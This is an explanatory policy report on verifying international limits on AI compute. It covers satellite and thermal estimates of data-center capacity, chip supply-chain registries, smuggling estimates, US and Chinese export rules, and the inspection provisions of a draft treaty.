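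IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Without better evidence, the analysts assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for everyone else.

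For Horinger, the estimate went through these steps:

1. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips, which need far denser cooling than ordinary servers. Four finished buildings with dense cooling remained.
2. The cooling model gave those four buildings 286 megawatts of IT power.
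3. Three of the four seemed to be running. In some images the cooling fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite records one color after another.
4. According to a published report, about 76% of the racks in the Horinger area were in use. Multiplying by that share leaves about 216 megawatts for all four buildings and 170 for the three that were running.
5. Images can't show the chip type. The analysts inferred it from what Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened, which gave roughly 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
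6. Huawei's disclosures put a 910C at about 0.76 of an H100 (it is a coincidence that this matches the occupancy rate). So the newer chips amount to about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the older ones bring the total to 81,000.

Cottier and Bye give a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000, so the top of the range is almost four times the bottom. The growth of the campus is easier to establish. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*:

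| Image date | What the image showed | Estimated H100-equivalents running |
|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2023 | Land clearing in all three zones | 0 |
| June 11, 2025 | First building finished, fans moving | 19,000 |
| May 12, 2026 | Second building finished, fans moving, cars parked in front | 41,000 |
| August 18, 2026 | Third building finished, fans moving | 81,000 |

Anyone following these images would have had 20 months' warning between the first cleared land and the first running building. Seismologists get no warning of a nuclear test. A state that moved chips into an existing building would give much less than 20 months' warning, because it would not need to clear land.

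### How far off the estimates can be

Analysts can test the cooling model where a government has published the true figure. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. Engineers assume 3 gallons a minute for each "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies 144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts, or 211.7 megawatts. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

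The result for Omaha was unusually good. Where the analysts had another figure to compare, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, and warns that product specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two. Its analysts tuned the model on some of the same reference figures, so the fit looks better than it would on new sites.

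Misidentifying cooling equipment is a worse error than miscounting it. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, though a single one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Converting power to computing adds another error. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (August 2026) puts SpaceX's largest data center, in Memphis, at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts of IT power, or about 1,175 per megawatt. Horinger's Huawei chips provide about 476 per megawatt. If the three running buildings at Horinger secretly held the same Nvidia chips as Colossus 2, the cooling towers would look the same, but the campus would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of the published range.

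Images can still expose a false claim. In January 2026, satellite images suggested that Colossus 2 had only 350 megawatts of cooling, though its owner had claimed a gigawatt (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*). The August figure shows that this estimate was out of date within months.

Much of the accuracy depends on documents that governments and companies chose to publish. In the United States, backup generators need air quality permits, which give their number and size. For one OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147. Even for Horinger, they used Huawei's disclosures, the reported occupancy rate and a local government notice that one building was complete. A state hiding a data center would publish none of this, so a monitor would have only the 286 megawatts and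 the moving fans, and would have to guess the rest.

### Heat, electricity records and spies

Thermal images can help show whether a data center is running, which a photograph of its cooling equipment cannot prove. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by the monitoring company SynMax, describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt building in Vineland whose cooling units were already on the roof. The drone's thermal camera showed a uniformly cold surface, so the building was not yet running. SynMax sells this kind of survey. Satellites can also take thermal images, though with less detail. Scher and Thiergart expect data centers to stand out because their chips run day and night, which keeps the building in a narrow temperature range while nearby buildings warm and cool.

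Each pixel in the Landsat 8 satellite's thermal images is 100 meters across, larger than many data centers. Long records partly make up for this. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center used 25 years of satellite images to show a heat island around a data center in Pando, Uruguay. SatVu's commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, has 3.5-meter pixels. At that resolution an analyst could probably tell a hot roof from a cold one, but the Federation of American Scientists leaves the use of thermal images on working data centers to future research.

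Electricity records offer an independent check. Most commercial buildings use more power by day than by night, while a data center draws nearly the same amount around the clock. But so do smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. A steady load of 10 megawatts is enough to put a site on a list of suspected sites, but it does not show that the site holds AI chips.

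An operator can also generate its own power, which keeps the site out of the utility's records. But that requires a power plant, which a monitor can look for. At the first Colossus data center in Memphis, a community group's airplane photographs showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, where permits had covered 15. The airplane was free to fly over Tennessee, but a government that wanted to hide a data center could close its airspace.

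Spies and intercepted communications can reveal what a building is for, which none of the other sources can. Baker and colleagues note how many people might talk. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, not counting builders and suppliers. That number may shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering. Governments also cannot easily publish intelligence without revealing how they got it, as with secret satellite images of missiles. Even so, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

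The money spent on a small data center is harder to hide than the building. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including the chips, so a 10-megawatt one would cost about $380 million. Whether outsiders notice the spending depends on who sells the parts and which banks handle the payments.

| Source | What it adds | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
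| Optical satellites | Buildings, cooling equipment, growth | Nobody, or a company that sells images |
| Thermal satellites | Whether the site is running | Nobody, or a company that sells images |
| Drones and aircraft | Finer detail and sharper heat images | The host state, which controls its airspace |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | The utility, and so in practice the host state |
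| Building and air quality permits | Planned size, number of generators | The host state's local governments |
| Financial records | Large purchases of chips and equipment | Banks and suppliers, often in third states |
| Spies and intercepts | Purpose, plans, hidden sites | Nobody |

States without satellites of their own buy images from a few companies, and the governments that license those companies can restrict what they sell.

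### The 10-megawatt limit

All of this works best on very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may fail below that size. The reason is the cooling equipment, which looks more and more ordinary as a site shrinks:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
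| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: the building needs only about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Little: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners on a 12-meter container | Not at all: 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

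The evidence for the limit is thin. It comes from one program, which the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed four smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis cannot show where detection becomes impossible, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public research. But the limit assumes that nobody is hiding the site. The two conclude that if a state tries to hide its data centers, monitors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

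Satellites detect heat, while the proposed agreements are written in terms of computation, so more efficient chips also increase the amount of computing that satellites can miss. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, 10 megawatts would power about 26,000 H100-equivalents of new chips after two years, instead of 10,000.

### Searching for one hidden site

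Catalogs of known data centers are far from complete. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten noted that Epoch AI had identified the sites housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The catalog has since grown, and by December 3 Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Companies bought most of the chips openly, so most of the remaining capacity is uncataloged rather than hidden. But a monitor looking for a secret site has to distinguish it from all the other unlisted ones.

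Koopmanschap and Barten use Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim's 2023 estimates of the number of sites. Pilz and Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 labeled data centers worldwide were above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts. Both counts are probably too low by now. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 facilities in China alone, with over 24 gigawatts of total capacity, or about 24 megawatts each on average. They also found that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

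An invented example shows how these numbers affect a search. One secret data center is hidden among 1,000 candidate sites, and another, elsewhere, is hidden among 20,000. Monitors have a signal, such as an odd pattern of cooling, that flags 90% of secret sites but also 5% of innocent ones. An agreement allows ten inspections a year, and inspectors choose at random from the flagged sites.

| | 1,000 candidates | 20,000 candidates |
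|---|---|---|
| Sites flagged by one signal | About 51 | About 1,000 |
| Chance that ten visits find the secret site | 18% | 0.9% |
| Sites flagged by two independent signals | About 3 | About 51 |
| Chance that ten visits find the secret site | 81% | 16% |

With the same signal, searching 20,000 candidate buildings is about twenty times harder than searching 1,000, because false alarms grow with the number of buildings. A second signal, such as electricity records, helps most if it is independent of the first. It would not be independent if one precaution defeated both signals, or if the host state controlled the utility. Splitting the chips among several small sites would give inspectors more chances to find one, but far more buildings would resemble each site.

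A real search would cover more than labeled data centers, since a state could disguise one as a factory. Scher and Thiergart conclude that detecting secret data centers looks difficult and that monitors should track the chips instead.

### Data centers on the seabed

Optical satellites cannot photograph a building 35 meters under water. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied whether a state could use the seabed to hide a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. They concluded that power and cooling would be manageable and that maintenance would be the main obstacle.

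In the best-known trial, Microsoft kept a sealed steel capsule of 864 servers, drawing 240 kilowatts, on the seabed off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the capsule held dry nitrogen and no people. But nobody could repair the failed servers until the capsule came up. Microsoft has since ended the project. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, the power of at least 625 such capsules.

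Large training runs need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Many repairs are manual, such as reseating a connector or cleaning dust off a fiber. A state could install extra equipment, at great cost and with delays, or keep sending ships, which monitors could see.

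Such a project would be easiest to detect during construction. The capsules are pressure vessels, and the shipyards best suited to making them are in the 14 to 17 countries that can design and build full-sized submarines. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that a cluster would need. These ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched its transponder off. Tracking the ships fails if the state laid the cables before monitoring began or passed the work off as an ordinary commercial job.

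Once the capsules were in place, heat would be a weak clue. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming of the sea surface with a simple balance:

warming = heat released / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of the mixed layer)

A 200-megawatt cluster 100 meters wide, in a current of 0.17 meters a second that mixes the top 10 meters, would warm the water by about 0.3 °C, which is as much as the sea surface varies naturally. This figure is 200 million watts divided by the product of water's heat capacity (4 million joules per cubic meter per °C), the current's speed, and the width and depth of the warmed water. In a lake or a sheltered inlet, where the water hardly moves, the same calculation gives warming of 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so thermal satellites are worth pointing at calm water.

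Sound travels better, and the electrical transformers in the capsules would hum steadily at 100 or 120 cycles a second. A microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers to hear them. That is inside the 22 kilometers of sea that belong to the coastal state, so placing one openly needs that state's permission. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same pitch, so monitors would need a robot submarine with sonar to confirm a suspicion. Teague and colleagues think an agreement would have to provide for that explicitly.

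They judge that a state would more likely hide a data center underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building, where technicians can reach the machines. For an underground site, monitors would look for excavation and an unexplained power supply. Scher and Thiergart add that intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, although these methods cannot distinguish a data center from other tunnels.

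### What the images leave open

Imagery can show that a large data center exists, roughly how big it is and how fast it is growing. At Horinger, it showed running capacity quadrupling between June 2025 and August 2026, and it placed the campus far behind the largest American one. Imagery could also be used to check compliance with some treaty rules, such as a freeze on new sites above 100 megawatts, if operators built any such sites in the open.

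A limit on training runs would be harder to check by satellite. By the run-time formula, at the same 40% utilization as before, 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days, with a range of 20 to 80 days across the confidence interval. Satellites could therefore show that Horinger has the capacity to break a limit of that size several times a year, but not whether it had ever done so.

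A seismometer records the banned explosion itself, but moving fans and warm roofs show that chips are working without showing what they compute. Images also don't show who is using the chips. SpaceX owns Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use it. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies' rental terms for a particular site are often secret, so analysts sometimes don't know who is using it or how much of it they use.

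## Counting AI chips where they are made

Satellite images can show how large a data center is, but not which AI chips it holds or how many. Monitors could instead count chips as they leave the factory. Nearly all advanced chips depend on a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands.

### The production chain

An AI chip consists mainly of logic dies, which are pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and memory. Chip factories, or fabs, make dies by projecting patterns of light onto a silicon wafer, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic dies.

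The logic die needs data very quickly, so high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies it from stacks of memory dies right beside the logic. Three companies dominate HBM production: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A packaging plant then mounts logic and memory on a shared base with dense wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, joins two logic dies to eight stacks of memory. TSMC dominates packaging too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to its process at a comparable scale or yield (the share of units that work).

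Analysts call such steps chokepoints because only one or a few firms in the world can perform them. They also take time. In its model of chip production, Epoch AI assumes that a chip takes five months to make from the start of the wafer, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, installing delivered chips can take weeks or months more. Someone counting chips at the factory could notice an unusual order well before anyone could train a model on them.

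### Whose consent the count needs

A state that imports its chips cannot stop its suppliers from keeping sales records, just as Iran cannot stop Russia from knowing how much fuel it has delivered to the Bushehr power plant. Even if the importing state expelled every inspector, its suppliers would still have those records and could refuse to ship more.

Counting chips at the factory needs the consent of the states where the chips and their parts are made, rather than of the state that uses them. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes it feasible to track new chips. They argue that in the worst case production could be stopped altogether, since only a few fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and machine suppliers would have to close. They consider only technical feasibility, and the commercial and legal obstacles to such a shutdown would be very large.

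### From the factory to the scrapyard

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, has drafted a treaty that relies on this kind of tracking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would locate existing chips, track new ones, and ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored site.

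A working system would need roughly these steps:

1. Inspectors at the fab record how many wafers go in and how many working dies come out.
2. The packaging plant gives each finished chip a serial number and stores it in the chip itself, because anyone can peel off a label.
3. The maker enters the number in a registry, with the chip's type, speed and first owner.
4. At each sale, the seller and the buyer both report the transfer, and the registry's staff investigate if only one of them does. The parties normally refuse to sell to anyone outside the agreement.
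5. When the chips reach a data center, inspectors compare the numbers in the racks with the registry.
6. Inspectors return later and ask to see particular chips, unless the chips can report their own location.
7. When a chip breaks or becomes obsolete, inspectors watch the owner destroy it before they strike it from the registry.

The count at the fab would be easy to falsify if it were the only check, since outsiders cannot see the yield. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and the fab reports 42 good ones when 48 work, it could hide six dies from every wafer. Over 3,400 wafers, that would be enough for about 10,000 chips of Blackwell's design. But those chips would also need 80,000 stacks of memory, so the memory makers' deliveries would exceed what the declared chips could use. To hide the extra chips, TSMC would need a memory maker in another country to falsify its books as well.

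Serial numbers make later checks efficient. Suppose a country has registered 10 million chips and has secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 0.1%, to a hidden site. If inspectors asked to see 3,000 chips chosen at random by serial number, they would have a 95% chance of choosing at least one of the missing chips (1 − 0.999^3000). The host could not deceive them by moving the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors, because each request is for one specific chip. The host could still blame a single missing chip on hardware failure or a clerical error, so the parties would have to agree on how many missing chips amount to a violation.

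Counting, numbering and registration happen in the supplier countries, but the checks on installation, location and scrapping happen in the host country and end if it withdraws its consent. Outsiders would then still know how many chips of each type the host had received and where each one was at the last check, but not where they went afterward.

### The balance in 2026

No such registry exists. The nearest thing to it is Epoch AI's estimate of who owns the world's AI chips, which its analysts build from company disclosures, industry research and news reports. Koopmanschap and Barten use it to draw up a rough balance:

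| | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier AI chips | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 | 17% |

They call the units chips, but the total fits Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes about 1 million H100-equivalents as roughly 5% of the world total.

The last two rows total about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for 450 clusters of 10,000. Each cluster could finish, in 29 days, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the ceiling in one of the proposed treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, enough for about 100 such clusters.

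Bookkeeping alone will probably never rule out a single cluster of that size. The cluster is 0.05% of the world's stock, so a monitor would have to account for 99.95% of all chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error about 100 times as large as the cluster. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" group, which inflated that group by around 1 million H100-equivalents.

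However, "not traced" means only that a public research project could not match the chips to a company, not that they are hidden. Many of the 3.36 million belong to smaller companies that bought them openly, and governments with access to sales records could probably name a large share of the owners. Some chips may not have reached their final owner yet, because Nvidia and other vendors record a sale when they deliver to an immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. The estimate also leaves out unsold stock.

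Tracing chips to companies is also of limited use. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so most of the chips OpenAI and Anthropic use are counted under other companies. Its estimate does not show where the chips are, and any of the named owners could break a limit on training.

### Chips sold before the count begins

Chips already sold would enter a registry only if their owners declared them or a government found them. Scher and colleagues propose searching for them by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this search has to succeed only once, at the start, if all new chips are controlled from then on.

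The longer governments wait to open a registry, the more chips they will have to find. The 20.2 million figure is for roughly the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that newly added computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Governments that opened a registry in January 2027 would therefore have to find more than 43 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 20 million if they had opened it a year earlier.

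The proposed treaties limit the amount of computation, and an H100 sold in 2023 still performs the same number of operations a second for as long as someone maintains it, although old chips eventually wear out and become a smaller share of the total as production grows.

### Smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers nevertheless brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The publicly alleged cases add up to much less:

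| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| All others | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations in the table.

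Bloomberg has investigated Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is the 50,000 in the table, and a registry would calculate it the same way. Such a gap justifies looking further but doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

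Epoch AI made the overall estimate in two ways. One started from the alleged cases, discounted them for error, and assumed that investigators had uncovered about a quarter of the trade (range 10% to 80%). The other multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by their typical sales. The results, 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, but the first depends most on the assumed detection rate, which the analysts based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

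Customs records offer another check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a comparison in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so importers had little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. A government cheating on a treaty would have reason to hide them, and it would control its own customs records.

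The smuggling figures therefore reflect conditions in which the receiving state has no duty to help. Under a treaty, China would have to register the chips and punish smugglers. If it later stopped cooperating, smuggling would probably be closer to the present level, enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

### Renting chips in another country

A developer can also rent chips that stay in a foreign data center. The registry would be correct even if someone in another country used those chips for a prohibited computation. When Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate in April 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips this way, subject to restrictions on certain uses and checks against sanctions lists.

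The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, tightened the rules on remote use in 2026. In January, it eased its review of applications to sell some advanced chips to China but attached conditions, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The total processing power of the exports may not exceed half of what goes to American customers, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Exporters must also describe how the buyer vets its own customers and list any intended remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. In May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licenses for advanced chips if the buyer's ultimate parent company was Chinese.

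The rule on remote access took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Advanced chips need a license if they go into data centers that supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a license because of the risk of diversion, except for qualifying buyers with an American parent.
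- Fabs and packaging plants have fewer ways to show that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

The stated aim of BIS (2026) is to keep data centers in third countries from being used to get around limits on chip exports. The rule helps verification by giving cloud companies a reason to find out who their customers are, information that a chip registry would lack. Shell companies can still hide a customer's ultimate parent, and a large user could split its work among several providers.

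China's own proposal treats remote use differently. On October 16 its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Chinese companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The draft would give Beijing a record of some of the AI technology leaving China but would not help outsiders count Chinese chips.

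### Chips made in China

Foreign suppliers cannot count chips that a state makes for itself. Huawei produced about 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that it would make 1.5 million this year:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
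| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips rely on foreign memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile this year. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028, or around 1% of Nvidia's output.

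The logic dies also depend on foreign technology. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy EUV machines and uses older ones that work with deep ultraviolet light, exposing each wafer several times to get finer patterns. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington wants the United States to also bar exports of the most capable of these older machines. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028.

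Suppliers have already lost track of some of what they made. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, although the United States had put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019. Even an exact count of dies at the fab does not show where the chips went if the fab has the wrong name for the customer. The November rule's new requirements for fabs and packaging plants address this weakness.

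Huawei's planned output for 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's. That share matters in a commercial race, but a treaty monitor would care more about the absolute number, which is enough for 88 clusters of 10,000. By the run-time formula, at 40% utilization, those clusters together could complete 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days. In practice they would take longer, partly because half of the planned chips are designed for the first stage of inference, in which a model processes the user's input. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

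Monitors could still use foreign suppliers' records to estimate how many chips, at most, China could make with imported HBM. But this estimate would already leave out the 750,000 chips that use other memory, and it will leave out more as Chinese HBM production grows. Under optimistic assumptions about China's memory industry, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. By then, a reliable count would require access to factories in China, and therefore China's permission.

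### Supplier control or mutual verification

In mid-November 2026 the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of an American supply-chain initiative called Pax Silica. The other signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, according to a photo caption in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026).

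The ten signatories include the home countries of all three leading HBM makers, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands, where ASML is based. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, and that the signatories had not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies.

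Beijing objected. A foreign ministry spokesperson said countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain.

According to Epoch AI's reading of customs records, 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Suppliers' records give Washington and its allies a fairly good idea of what China has imported, but they give Beijing no comparable way to check American chips. The same governments also use such records to deny chips to China, so the count is an export control, and a Chinese government would have little reason to accept it as verification. The count may also become less complete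 over time, because each new restriction gives China another reason to make chips that foreign suppliers cannot count. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Defenders of chip tracking can reply that it need not be one-sided. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first members of the governing council, and each makes its own checks on the other. Chinese inspectors could count chips at TSMC and Micron while American inspectors counted them at SMIC and at CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Both would have access to the same registry and would visit data centers in the other's country.

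The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for mutual inspection at factories. American inspectors lived near a missile plant in Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union, and Soviet inspectors lived near one in Magna, Utah. For 13 years they checked shipments at the gates without going onto the production lines. Checking only at the gates could also protect the manufacturing secrets of chip fabs. But a tray of chips fits in a backpack, while a missile needs a truck or a railcar, so inspectors would have to search much more of what left a fab. They would also want to count the wafers and memory going in.

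China, the United States and Taiwan would each have to make concessions. American inspectors at Chinese packaging plants might find smuggled memory, so China would want an assurance about past violations before it let them in. The United States would have to let China see how many chips American military and intelligence agencies buy, or persuade China to accept a gap in the registry. Taiwan would have to let Chinese officials into its most important factories, which would be very hard for its government to accept.

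A reciprocal system would also need the host's consent again, this time to inspect its fabs. If China expelled the inspectors, other states could no longer count newly made Chinese chips, but they would still have records of the chips China had imported and could stop selling it more. If the United States withdrew, China could not cut off America's chip supply in the same way. It could restrict exports of rare earths, which American industry needs, but it still would not know how many chips the United States had.

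## Checking declared data centers from the inside

A chip registry can show how many chips a data center should hold, and a satellite can show that the building is running. To learn whether the chips are training a prohibited model, verifiers have to observe some of the computation from inside the building. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has detailed rules for this.

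### What a state would have to declare

The draft limits training runs by their total computation and clusters (groups of chips that can work together) by their size:

| Limit | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Any larger training run needs approval and monitoring |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may spend more than this on further training of an existing model |
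| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may carry out a larger training run |
| Covered chip cluster | Speed of more than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 GB of chip memory | The cluster must be in a declared, monitored facility |

Developers had already passed the Strict Threshold when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the threshold below that to leave room for better algorithms.

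The limit on clusters keeps undeclared chips too slow for large training runs. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An evader could get around this by training one model on many small clusters connected over the internet. The draft prohibited such networks from the start, but its original definition of a covered cluster considered only speed. An owner caught with one small cluster could therefore deny that it was part of a larger network.

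In April 2026 MIRI added the memory limit. The old definition would have allowed 32 chips with an H100's memory but half its speed in one undeclared cluster, and the new one allows 16. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sites. These figures are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller published experiments.

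Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to bring all its covered clusters into declared facilities. It would also have to give the coalition's technical body a register of their locations, types and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. Large data centers could stay where they are and keep their current owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

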